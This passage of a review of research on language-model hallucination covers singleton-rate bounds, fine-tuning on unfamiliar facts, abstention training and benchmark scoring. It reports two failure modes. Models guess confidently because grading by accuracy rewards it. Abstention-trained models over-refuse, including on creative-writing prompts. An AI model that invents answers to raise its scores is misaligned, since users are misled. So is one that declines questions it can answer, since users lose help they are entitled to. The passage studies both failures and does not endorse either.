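Kalai and colleagues summarise the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of them. The exact bound is lower. With 364 wrong dates per person, a singleton rate of 20% and $\delta=0$, a million training examples give

$$0.20-\frac{2}{364}-\frac{35+6\ln 10^6}{1000}=0.200-0.005-0.118\approx 0.077 .$$

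Kalai and colleagues also prove an upper bound in the supplement. They construct a calibrated model that memorises every answer it has seen and guesses uniformly among the options for all other questions. With 99% probability, its error rate is at most $\mathrm{sr}-\mathrm{sr}/(M+1)+13/\sqrt N$, where $M$ is the largest number of wrong answers for any question.

| Training examples | Minimum error rate for any calibrated model | Maximum error rate for the constructed model |
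|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | no guarantee | 24.1% |
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 1 billion | 18.9% | 20.0% |
| 1 trillion | 19.4% | 19.9% |

So "at least 20%" is a rounded figure for very large datasets. The minimum always stays slightly below 20%, because the $2/364$ term remains no matter how much data there is. Below about 330,000 examples, the formula gives a negative number, so it provides no guarantee.

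The figure for a million examples is low mostly because the proof gives a loose bound. A lemma in the supplement shows that the missing mass for a million examples is very likely within about 1.1 percentage points of the singleton rate. In the example with 1,610 mentions, the formula provides no guarantee, yet the calibrated model still makes false claims 19.9% of the time. The 20% singleton rate is an illustration, not a measurement of any real training set.

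### How well the premises hold

The assumption of error-free data makes the result stronger, since models trained on real text also pick up its mistakes. The theorem also assumes that users' questions come up in the same proportions as in the training data. Kalai and colleagues call this unrealistic and say that error rates may be higher when the proportions differ. That seems right for questions unlike anything in the data. But if users mostly ask about famous people, whose birthdays appear many times, they'll get fewer false answers than the singleton rate suggests.

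Many real facts are less arbitrary than birthdays. For example, a person's name is a clue to their birthplace, so a guess is right more often than chance and the bound is weaker. The bound also fails when there are few possible answers. A true-or-false question has only one wrong answer, so the second term alone subtracts 200% from the bound. Kalai and colleagues prove a different theorem for multiple-choice questions. It bounds errors by how well any model of a given type could classify the options.

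More training data doesn't necessarily reduce the singleton rate, because it adds new facts that appear only once as well as repeating old ones. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many collections with a few very common items and many rare ones, a constant fraction of items appears exactly once, however large the collection grows. They give the minutes of public meetings as a likely source of such facts. Developers also remove duplicate documents from training data, which presumably leaves more facts mentioned only once.

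The theory fits the observation that models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, since these appear many times in the training data. But it does not easily explain invented references, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Authors want people to find their work, so a real paper usually appears on a personal web page, in a CV and in several indexes. The singleton rate for references should therefore be low, and Kalai and Vempala concluded that there is no statistical need for models to invent references.

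Kalai and colleagues attribute these errors to poor models. A neural network stores titles less reliably than a database built from the same text would. Their clearest example is a much simpler model, the trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. Whether a sentence begins "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", the model predicts the next word from "out of" alone, so it has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". If the two sentences are equally common, it gets at least half of them wrong, no matter how often they appear in training.

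Theorem 1 still applies to poor models, but it explains much less in their case. For birthdays, anyone with the training data can count singletons and predict a minimum error rate before training the model. For references, the misclassification rate comes from the trained model's probabilities, so the theorem mainly restates that the model has stored the references badly. The same is true of US senators' colleges, which Ravichander and colleagues found that models got wrong even though the correct colleges were commonly in the data. The singleton rate is thus a minimum for one cause of false claims, and a model's total error rate can be much higher. Kalai and Vempala therefore conclude that looking facts up in a database can help even if the database contains nothing beyond the training data.

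### Whether giving up calibration is enough

Because the bound subtracts $\delta$, a miscalibrated model could in principle make fewer false claims. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, examine whether miscalibration is enough to avoid them. They use Kalai and Vempala's setting and define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it writes a statement that isn't in its training data. Every training statement is true in this setting, so every false statement is new.

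The converse almost holds. Suppose that at most $K$ statements are true, that $|U|$ statements are missing from the training data, and that all of the missing ones are equally likely to be true given that data. Then for any $\eta$ between $K/|U|$ and 1, with a probability of at least $1-\eta$,

$$\text{hallucination rate}\;\ge\;\text{innovation rate}\times\Big(1-\frac{K}{\eta\,|U|}\Big).$$

If $K/|U|$ is one in a thousand and $\eta$ is 5%, at least 98% of the new statements the model writes are false. The formula doesn't include calibration. If a model spreads its guesses over many new statements, nearly all of them are false, and if it concentrates on a few, it can't tell which ones are true. Miscalibration helps only if the model writes fewer new statements.

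Das and Srivastava's result depends heavily on the assumption that all new statements are equally likely to be true. It doesn't hold for every kind of fact. A model that has learned to add can correctly write sums it has never seen, and rewording a known fact also produces a new true statement. Kalai and Vempala exclude such systematic facts from their analysis. The assumption is reasonable for arbitrary facts, and the result then implies that a model has few ways to avoid false claims other than repeating what it has seen or declining to answer.

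Experiments on these relationships have mostly used very simple models. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2026) tested how false claims relate to facts seen once and to miscalibration. Kalai and colleagues say the results largely support the theory. Das and Srivastava repeated Miao and Kearns's experiments with n-gram models, which predict each word from a fixed number of previous words, and found that the hallucination rate exactly matched the innovation rate.

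They then trained n-gram models on 2,350 customer reviews and had people and four language models judge whether each output could be a review. For every judge, the hallucination rate closely followed the innovation rate. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the test detects nonsense more than false claims, so a fluent review of a meal nobody ate would pass. None of this shows how closely the singleton rate predicts errors in a modern language model, and outsiders can rarely check because developers seldom release their training data.

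### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Despite the title of their paper, Kalai and Vempala write that their result does not mean hallucination is inevitable. Xu and colleagues (2024) argue that it is inevitable, using computability theory, the study of which problems no program can solve.

OpenAI replies that anyone could build a model that never hallucinates, using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and having it say "I don't know" to everything else. A program can decline to answer a problem it can't solve. For example, if someone asks for the contents of an encrypted message, decrypting it may be infeasible, but "I don't know" is a valid response. OpenAI concludes that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, and even that conclusion assumes the base model is calibrated.

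This reply seems correct, but the lookup system avoids errors by answering very few questions. In separate theoretical work, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2025) studied the trade-off between avoiding invalid output and covering the full range of valid output. OpenAI summarises this and related work as showing that, for broad classes of languages, any model that generalises beyond its training data will either produce invalid output or fail to produce everything that is valid. Researchers call the second failure "mode collapse".

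*Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues, 2025) describes the game behind these results, which Kleinberg and Mullainathan introduced in 2024. An adversary picks a language from a known list and reveals its sentences one by one. After each sentence, the generator must produce a new one, and it wins if, from some point on, all its sentences belong to the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed that a generator can always win, but its sentences may come from an ever smaller part of the language. For example, a program that writes "I generated 1", "I generated 2" and so on would count as a successful generator of English.

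Later work softened the trade-off. Kleinberg and Wei found a generator whose output covers at least an eighth of the language in the long run, for any list of examples. Mehrotra and colleagues then showed that if invalid sentences keep appearing in the data forever, however rarely, no generator can guarantee such coverage for every list unless the adversary must also present simpler examples before harder ones. All of these results apply only after an unspecified amount of data, so they don't establish how much a real model would have to leave out to reach a given error rate.

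For arbitrary facts, a model can lose very few correct answers by declining to guess. Suppose the model that knows 800 of the 1,000 birthdays says "I don't know" about the other 200 people. Its false claims fall from 19.9% of its output to zero, and it loses only the lucky guesses, which made up about 0.05%. $\delta$ rises from 0 to 20%. The model now predicts its training source less well, because that source never says "I don't know", but it is a better source of information. If post-training works as intended, it should make this kind of change.

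The example assumes that the model can tell the 800 people from the 200. A database can do this by checking for an entry, but a neural network has no entries to check. Without some internal sign of whether it has learned a fact, it will decline questions it could have answered.

### Changing the pretraining signal

Another approach is to get more facts into the model, so that it has fewer to guess. Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PretrainRL*, attempt this by adding preference optimisation to base-model training. They target facts that the model has probably seen but stored badly. They argue that common facts crowd out rare ones. If the training data describes brand A's shoes as red a thousand times more often than it describes brand B's as blue, a model can reach a low loss by associating shoes with red and ignoring the brand. For brand B, it then gives red a much higher probability than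 blue. When they asked a base model what Yungay is the capital of, the correct answer, Yungay Province, came 29th among its top 50 candidates, with a probability of about $6\times10^{-33}$.

To find which wrong answers the model is likely to give, they collect its most probable answers for each type of question and keep the 20 most common. They pair the correct answer to each question with five wrong ones from this pool, then train on the sum of a DPO loss on these pairs and an ordinary next-token loss on the correct answer. The next-token loss is necessary because DPO can widen the gap between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers by only making the wrong one less likely.

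On PopQA, the combined method raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model from 13% to 38%. Next-token training alone on the same facts reached 30%, and DPO alone reduced accuracy to 10%. With 14 billion parameters, the combined method raised accuracy from 19% to 63%. Its advantage over next-token training alone varied by model. On Llama3-8B, next-token training cut accuracy from 24% to 13%, while the combined method raised it to 50%.

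These gains probably reflect memorisation of the tested facts more than a general reduction in false claims. Liu and colleagues built their training set from about 13,000 of PopQA's questions, nearly all of them. Their accuracy figures also don't separate abstentions from wrong answers. If the 4-billion-parameter model answered every question, it still got 62% wrong after training, even though it had practised most of them. In terms of Theorem 3, the method reduces the missing mass for facts in its training set but not for other facts.

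The 4-billion-parameter model's results on other skills were mixed, although Liu and colleagues describe the effect as not noticeable. Its score fell from 72% to 66% on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and from 84% to 81% on school mathematics problems, but rose from 14% to 17% on harder mathematics. Supervised fine-tuning did far more damage, reducing the school mathematics score to below 1%.

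The claim that this training belongs in pretraining has less support. Despite its name, PretrainRL continues training finished base models. Liu and colleagues argue that post-trained models resist new knowledge, but when they applied the method to a post-trained version of the 4-billion-parameter model, its PopQA accuracy rose from 11% to 33%, a gain of 23 percentage points, compared with 25 for the base model.

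## What fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts teaches a model

Developers use SFT to teach a base model how to answer questions, but some of the example answers contain facts that are new to the model. In a 2023 talk, John Schulman of OpenAI argued that imitating such answers teaches a model to make things up. Goldberg (2023) spelled out the argument in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*.

Suppose a training example pairs a question about where a little-known chemist was born with the answer "Lyon". If the model has already learned this fact, training strengthens its tendency to answer from facts it has learned. If it hasn't, training still makes "Lyon" more likely. The model may just memorise the pair, which does little harm. But if it generalises to new questions, as developers want, the example teaches it to name a plausible town whether or not it has learned the right one. Training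 on "I don't know" can cause the opposite problem, because a model trained to give this reply to a question it could have answered learns to withhold facts.

The trainer can't tell from the text which case applies, since the same answer may be familiar to one model and new to another. Goldberg's example is a developer who trains an open model to copy the answers of a GPT model. The open model learns to state facts that only the GPT model knew, and may learn to decline questions that only the GPT model couldn't answer. He concluded that truthfulness requires reinforcement learning, which scores answers that the model writes itself. Some readers of his post objected that updating all of a model's parameters could add the new facts to its knowledge, as pretraining does.

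### Effects on facts the model already knew

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, studied what happens when a model learns new facts this way. They used PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, and short factual questions such as "Where is Paris located?" To find out what the model knew, they asked each question with ten different sets of four worked examples. For each set they took the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples. They sorted the questions into four categories:

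- HighlyKnown (24%): the most probable answer was right with every set of examples.
- MaybeKnown (23%): it was right with some sets.
- WeaklyKnown (17%): it was never right, but some random samples were.
- Unknown (36%): the model never gave the right answer.

They then fine-tuned copies of the model on training sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown facts, and tested them on other questions. The models learned Unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Test accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when a model had learned most of the known facts but few of the Unknown ones, and fell as it learned the rest. A linear formula fitted the results well:

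$$\text{accuracy (\%)}\approx 36.9+7.3\,k-8.3\,u,$$

where $k$ and $u$ are the numbers of known and Unknown facts that the model has learned to reproduce, each divided by the size of the training set. The harm came from learning the Unknown facts, not from their mere presence. Removing them made almost no difference to models stopped at the peak, but it helped a great deal after 50 passes, when the models had memorised everything.

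Gekhman and colleagues also trained models on one category at a time.

| Facts in the training set | Test accuracy at the best stopping point | Test accuracy after 50 passes | Accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

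After memorising only Unknown facts, the model failed 44% of the test questions it had reliably answered before. The best training set was MaybeKnown, not HighlyKnown, because practice on half-known facts helped the model answer other questions about such facts.

The damage extended to types of questions missing from the training set. For example, learning where places are located could reduce accuracy on questions about who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues took this as evidence that the model had learned a general habit of answering without a basis in its knowledge, as the imitation argument predicts.

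But the same results could come from forgetting. The imitation argument mainly concerns questions whose answers the model never knew, while much of the damage here was to questions it used to get right. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment on three open models and favoured forgetting as the explanation. In the smallest model, accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned Unknown facts. Without Unknown facts in the training set, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

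One experiment tested whether fine-tuning teaches a model a habit of stating unfamiliar facts or makes it forget what it knew. It involved teaching a model which countries various invented places are in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If the model were learning a habit, both kinds should do similar damage. After a million new facts, accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 points with the realistic names but by no more than 4 with the codes. With 10,000 facts, the drop was 10.3 points for realistic names, 7.2 for names with one piece of code mixed in, 3.8 for names with two, and 2.1 for pure codes.

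Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simplified picture of memory, in which the model links an internal representation $k$ of each subject to a direction $u$ for its answer. Teaching it that a new subject $j$ has the answer $a$ changes the score of any answer $y$ for an old subject $h$ by about

$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\,u_a-\bar u\rangle\,\langle k_j,\,k_h\rangle ,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar u$ is the average answer direction under the model's current prediction. The last factor is the overlap between the two subjects. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also pushes Milan towards Greece, while a random code barely overlaps with Milan. The formula predicts which facts suffer most, not how many the model will lose.

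Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, found similar interference in a small model trained from scratch on invented biographies. The model first learned general statistics, such as how common each birthplace was. Its performance then plateaued before it started to learn facts about individuals, and the length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. When the plateau ended, before any fine-tuning, the model also began to hallucinate, making confident false predictions about people who were not in its training data, though with less confidence than for people who were.

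When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on biographies of new people, it lost much of what it knew about the old ones within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Unlike in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, early stopping would not have prevented this. Mixing old biographies into the new data helped the model recover but didn't prevent the initial drop. The attention patterns, which control how the model retrieves a fact, hardly changed. This suggests that the new facts were corrupting associations stored in the feed-forward layers.

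The fixes that Kaplan and colleagues tested fit this explanation. When they updated only the attention layers, the model learned the question format but only 1% of the Unknown facts, and its accuracy on known facts outside the training set stayed at 93%. They also tried self-distillation, freezing a copy of the model after one pass over known facts and using it as the reference for a KL penalty during the rest of training. The model then learned nearly all the new facts, and its accuracy on old ones fell by about 2 points instead of 15. On 15,000 ordinary instruction examples, self-distillation reduced the drop from 7.4 points to 1.7 without lowering answer quality, as judged by another model.

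Forgetting therefore probably explains much of the damage that Gekhman and colleagues measured. It is less clear that forgetting explains the effect on other types of question, because the experiment with invented places covered only one type.

### Effects on questions the model can't answer

Kaplan and colleagues count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model used to get the question right. Their results therefore don't show how SFT affects questions that the model could never answer. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested this on Llama 2 7B. They reasoned that a model has trouble learning the right answer to each unfamiliar question, but can still reduce its training loss by learning what answers to unfamiliar questions usually look like. The best it can do without using the question is

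$$P_{\mathrm{unf}}=\arg\min_P\sum_{i\in\text{unfamiliar}}\mathcal L(P,s_i),$$

where $s_i$ is the training answer to question $i$ and $\mathcal L$ is the loss. Kang and colleagues call this a "blind guess" and predicted that the model would fall back on it whenever a new question was unfamiliar.

The first experiment compared two models fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions. In one model's training set, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the other's, they were always B or C. As test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over all four options, and the second's approached an even split between B and C. Both models still favoured the right answer on familiar questions.

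A further experiment used trivia questions with three sets of labels. A model trained on the true answer to every question gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. A model trained to say "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions said it more often as new questions became less familiar. A third model was trained to say "I don't know" just as often, but to randomly chosen questions, and it declined familiar and unfamiliar questions about equally often.

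These results support the imitation argument more directly, because they show a model copying the form of answers it had no basis for. But they also show that SFT can teach a model to abstain if the trainer knows which questions are unfamiliar to it.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, found a related effect in longer answers. They fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on several versions of an instruction dataset. Each version had the same 302 refusals, plus 1,777 other answers that varied in how many of their factual claims the base model already knew. They then asked each fine-tuned model for biographies of 500 people.

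| Known share of factual claims in training | Claims supported | People it declined to describe |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51.8% | 214 |
| 50% | 39.5% | 13 |
| 0% | 39.1% | 4 |

Every version included the same 302 refusals, but the model learned to decline often only when the other answers contained no unfamiliar facts. We would expect this from the blind-guess account, since in the other versions most unfamiliar facts came with a confident answer. Unlike in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, the harm did not grow in proportion to the share of unfamiliar facts, and a 50% share did about as much harm as 100%. The answers in the 0% version were also shorter, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled.

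### Removing unfamiliar facts from the answers

One remedy is to train only on facts the model already knows. Becker and colleagues break each training answer into claims and use another model to write five questions about each claim. The base model answers each question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two questions get an answer that supports it and at most two get an answer that contradicts it. The other model then rewrites the training answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

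For the biographies, this raised the share of supported claims from 36% to 56%. Supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561, while unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to 2,000 (calculated from the published figures). The model declined to describe 252 of the 500 people, compared with 4 after ordinary SFT. The ordinary SFT model had hallucinated about nearly all of those 252.

General capability dropped only slightly, with the average score on four benchmarks falling from 69.8 to 68.9. But the model refused 30 of 541 prompts in a test of instruction following, mostly requests for creative writing, so its refusals had spread to tasks that require little factual knowledge.

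Newman and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, compared training on human-written text with training on a model's own text. They filtered claims either by checking them against Wikipedia or with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal state and predicts whether a claim is true. These are their results for biographies by Mistral-7B:

| Training text | Claims supported | Claims per answer | Declined |
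|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 30% | 63 | 1% |
| Wikipedia | 55% | 10 | 27% |
| Wikipedia, filtered by probe | 67% | 11 | 32% |
| Model's own text, random claims | 53% | 13 | 29% |
| Model's own text, checked against Wikipedia | 70% | 11 | 28% |
| Model's own text, filtered by probe | 77% | 11 | 29% |

The text the probe selected contained more false claims than the text checked against Wikipedia, yet training on it produced a more accurate model. This fits the imitation argument that a fact's familiarity to the model matters as well as its truth. But claims only the probe accepted also tended to be less detailed, and vague claims are easier to get right.

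Much of the improvement came from making fewer claims. Keeping a random selection of claims produced about half of the gain, and the best model made roughly 8 supported claims per answer, compared with 19 for the original. Filtering still matters. Becker and colleagues found no improvement over ordinary SFT when they trained a model on its own unfiltered answers.

### Relabelling failed questions as "I don't know"

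A developer can use unfamiliar facts to teach abstention instead of removing them. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked the model each training question, kept the correct answer as the training target if the model got it right, and otherwise trained it to express uncertainty. On models with up to 13 billion parameters, this greatly increased accuracy on the questions the models answered, and larger models benefited more.

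That measure ignores correct answers lost through abstention, but Gekhman and colleagues published enough to estimate the loss. They took a training set in which half the facts were Unknown and replaced the answers to those with "I don't know". At the best stopping point, the model trained without this relabelling answered every question and got 43% right. The model trained with it answered 59% of the questions and got 62% of those right. Per 100 questions, correct answers fell from 43 to about 36 and wrong answers from 57 to about 22. Relabelling also prevented the usual decline from longer training, with accuracy on attempted questions unchanged after 50 passes, though the model attempted slightly fewer.

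Some of the lost correct answers were probably lucky guesses, but others were facts the model had learned to withhold. One cause is that developers write the labels before training, which then changes what the model can answer. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) demonstrates this on Llama 3 8B. After the model was fine-tuned on the questions it answered most accurately and confidently, its accuracy improved on 69% of the questions it had previously got right less than half the time. Fine-tuning may have helped it use facts it already half knew, as it did in Gekhman and colleagues' experiments.

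A question the model failed at the start keeps its "I don't know" label even if the model can later answer it. Training then penalises a correct answer, and the model may generalise by declining other questions it could answer. The paper calls this "dynamic conflict" and considers it a major cause of over-refusal. The 69% includes small improvements, so it overstates how many labels become wrong. Retesting the model and updating the labels during training could reduce the problem. Reinforcement learning largely avoids it by scoring the model's current answers.

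### Borderline questions

Even a fresh label can be misleading if the model answers a question correctly only some of the time. Suppose it gets each of many questions right 40% of the time. If the developer tests each question once, they will label about 40% with the correct answer and the rest with "I don't know". Training on these labels then pushes the model to answer some questions and not others, even though it was equally likely to get each one right.

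A stricter variant of R-Tuning samples ten answers to each question and keeps the question only if all ten are right or all ten are wrong. Fewer than 1% of these questions would be kept.

An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, remove borderline questions with a probe that predicts from the model's internal state whether it will answer correctly. They keep only the 25% of questions with the clearest predictions and use those predictions to label each question with either the correct answer or "I don't know". Their main score combines how well the model answers questions it originally got right and how well it declines those it got wrong. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, Llama 3 8B scored 77.1 with this method and 74.4 with R-Tuning. On the harder SimpleQA, the scores were 30.7 and 25.4, respectively. The gains were smaller for Qwen3 8B, at 2.6 points on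 TriviaQA and 0.7 on SimpleQA.

The test classifies a question as known if the original model answered it correctly, even by a lucky guess. The training labels have a similar weakness.

Discarding borderline questions could also make a model worse at using facts it only half knows, since Gekhman and colleagues got their best results from training on MaybeKnown facts. An and colleagues' results don't show such a loss relative to R-Tuning. Their method did better on the part of the score for answering known questions in seven of eight comparisons across two models and four datasets. But removing borderline questions from training doesn't determine what a model should do when a user asks one. Whether it should attempt a question that it gets right 40% of the time depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, which an SFT label can't express.

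## Why grading by accuracy rewards guessing

On most benchmarks a wrong answer costs no more than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that this is why false claims, once pretraining has produced them, survive post-training. Their argument has four steps:

1. Most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention.
2. Under that scoring, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.
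3. Developers choose training data, methods and finished models partly by these scores.
4. A method that turns false claims into abstentions usually loses some correct answers too. It therefore looks like a step backwards, and developers have a reason not to adopt it.

The first two steps are easy to check. The other two concern how companies make decisions, and the evidence for them is weaker.

### Why a guess beats an abstention

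An answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, while abstaining earns 0. Kalai and colleagues prove this for a test-taker who isn't sure which answers the grader will accept. Let $g(r)$ be 1 if the grader accepts response $r$ and 0 if not, with $g(r)=0$ for every abstention. The expected score of a response is the probability that the grader accepts it. If the grader accepts at least one answer from a finite list, the test-taker must assign some answer on that list a nonzero probability of being accepted, and that answer has a higher expected score than any abstention.

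Grading by accuracy rewards guessing no matter how much the model knows, because even a random guess at a birthday is occasionally right. OpenAI points out that even when a model can search the web, binary grading still rewards a guess whenever the search fails to settle the question.

The proof assumes that abstaining is never the correct response, but some tests break this assumption on purpose. One bias benchmark includes a question about who planted a bomb. The passage mentions only two people running from the scene, so the correct answer is "I don't know."

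### What popular benchmarks reward

To check the first step, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four sources: two leaderboards that combine existing tests (HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard) and two influential tests with their own leaderboards (SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam). Nine of the ten give no credit for "I don't know".

| Scoring method | Benchmarks | Credit for "I don't know" |
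|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice or exact match | GPQA, MMLU-Pro, BBH, MuSR | None |
| Match with a reference answer, usually judged by a model | Omni-MATH, MATH (level 5), Humanity's Last Exam | None |
| Automatic checks of the output | IFEval, SWE-bench | None |
| Ten-point scale, judged by a model | WildBench | Partial |

Even WildBench, which uses real user chats, may favour made-up answers. Under its instructions, a response that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4 points, and "I don't know" probably counts as one. A fair response with some factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6.

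Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, but this doesn't measure hallucination. A model gets a perfect calibration score if it answers every question wrongly with 0% confidence, and the worst possible score if it answers them all correctly with that same confidence.

The survey covers only ten benchmarks and dates from mid-2025. Most of the benchmarks test reasoning, coding or instruction following more than recall of facts, and a failed software patch, for example, isn't an extrinsic hallucination. The argument therefore holds only if a habit of attempting every mathematics problem carries over to questions about people and dates. That is plausible, but a survey of scoring rules can't show it.

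Kalai and colleagues don't think that adding more hallucination benchmarks would solve the problem, because abstaining would still lower a model's score on every test that counts only correct answers. OpenAI contrasts this with a model that opens too many replies with "Certainly". One new test can fix that habit, because dropping the word doesn't lower any other score.

### o4-mini and GPT-5-mini

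The main example compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. Kalai and colleagues ran the test themselves, so their figures differ somewhat from the ones OpenAI published earlier. They asked each question once on its own and once with an instruction never to abstain.

| Model | Instruction | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
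| o4-mini | Always guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Always guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without the instruction, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. Deducting even a tenth of a point per error would put GPT-5-mini ahead.

With the instruction, GPT-5-mini has the higher accuracy. Its correct answers rise by 5.8 points and its wrong answers by 55.9. If its other answers stayed much the same, only about 9% of the extra answers were right. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy rewards the 5.8-point gain without penalizing the much larger rise in wrong answers.

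### How large a penalty should be

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs $L$ points and an abstention earns 0. An answer with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p-L(1-p)$. This is above zero only if

$$p>\frac{L}{1+L}.$$

| Penalty $L$ | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds | Expected score at 60% | Expected score at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
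| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | −1.0 |

For a question that a model gets right 40% of the time, the break-even penalty for a wrong answer is two-thirds of a point. If the penalty is larger, the model should decline to answer.

Examiners have long penalized wrong answers. OpenAI cites India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams and earlier versions of the American SAT as examples. On a question with four options, a penalty of a third of a point means that answering gains points on average only if the chance of being right is above 25%, so blind guessing gains nothing on average.

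A grader can create the same incentive by giving partial credit for abstaining. If an abstention earns $t=L/(1+L)$ and a wrong answer earns 0, the threshold is again $t$. With $t=0.75$, for example, a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above 75%. Kalai and colleagues prefer this version because it is easier to understand.

No single penalty suits every question. Kalai and colleagues note that making up an acronym's meaning does less harm than making up an elevator's capacity. The net score used for AA-Omniscience, correct answers minus wrong ones, corresponds to $L=1$. That penalty is too lenient for a question about an elevator's capacity and perhaps too strict for someone who just wants ideas.

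### Stating the rule in the question

Most earlier benchmarks with penalties applied them only at the scoring stage, so the model could not know how cautious to be. Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", which state the scoring rule in the question itself. They also want developers to add these rubrics to existing benchmarks, not only to special hallucination tests.

When a benchmark doesn't state its penalty for errors, a high penalty favors cautious models and no penalty favors models that guess. If the benchmark states the penalty, a single model can do well in both cases by guessing when errors carry no penalty and declining to answer when the penalty is high. The benchmark can then measure whether the model adjusts to the penalty.

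Kalai and colleagues tested how open rubrics would affect the case for adopting a method that reduces hallucination. They gave all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four leading models of the time and used a simple consistency check, in which the model answers each question twice and judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer. Otherwise, it says "I don't know".

The table shows each result without the check and then with it. The error rates are calculated from the published scores.

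| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Wrong answers, no rule stated | Score at $L=1$, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | *28% → 9%* | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | *44% → 14%* | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | *47% → 15%* | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | *30% → 20%* | 0.14 → 0.17 |

For GPT-5, the check removed about 30 wrong answers per 100 questions at a cost of 7 correct ones. A developer looking only at accuracy would see a loss of 7 points. With the scoring rule stated and a penalty of 1, the same check is an improvement for all four models. (The model may actually have been GPT-5.2. The notes published with the code, *Reproducing the experiments*, give that name alongside the same total cost, $2,778.56.)

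Much of this benefit comes from the penalty itself, even when the model isn't told about it. When GPT-5's original answers are scored with a hidden penalty of 1 point, the check raises the score from 0.05 to 0.28. For all four models, a hidden penalty of a little over half a point would have been enough to favour the check.

With the open rubric, the check slightly raised every model's accuracy when errors carried no penalty, from 0.50 to 0.51 for GPT-5. The rubric's supposed advantage is that the check no longer hurts then, but Kalai and colleagues changed the method for this condition. Because abstaining was pointless, when a model's two answers disagreed, it picked the better one instead of declining. The result shows that a second answer can be useful under either rule, not that a method that only abstains would stop lowering accuracy.

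Stating the rule also changed the models' behaviour without the check. GPT-5's score at $L=1$ rose from 0.05 to 0.18. Claude Opus 4.5 had declined about a third of the questions. When it had to guess, its accuracy rose from 37% to 46%, so ordinary accuracy had made it look less knowledgeable than it was.

The models still didn't abstain enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so a program that always said "I don't know" would have beaten them. If a model attempts a share $q$ of the questions and gets a share $a$ of those right, its score is

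$$q\,\big[a-L(1-a)\big]=q\,(1+L)\,(a-t).$$

A negative score therefore means that $a$ is below the threshold $t$. Even when given the rule, the models got fewer than 75% of their attempted answers right at $L=3$ and fewer than 90% at $L=9$.

### Whether models follow a stated threshold

With one exception, the four models in the case study abstained more when the stated threshold was higher. Smaller models may respond to the mention of abstaining and ignore the threshold. Moon (2026) tested this in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* on 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using Kalai and colleagues' wording and questions from TriviaQA and PopQA.

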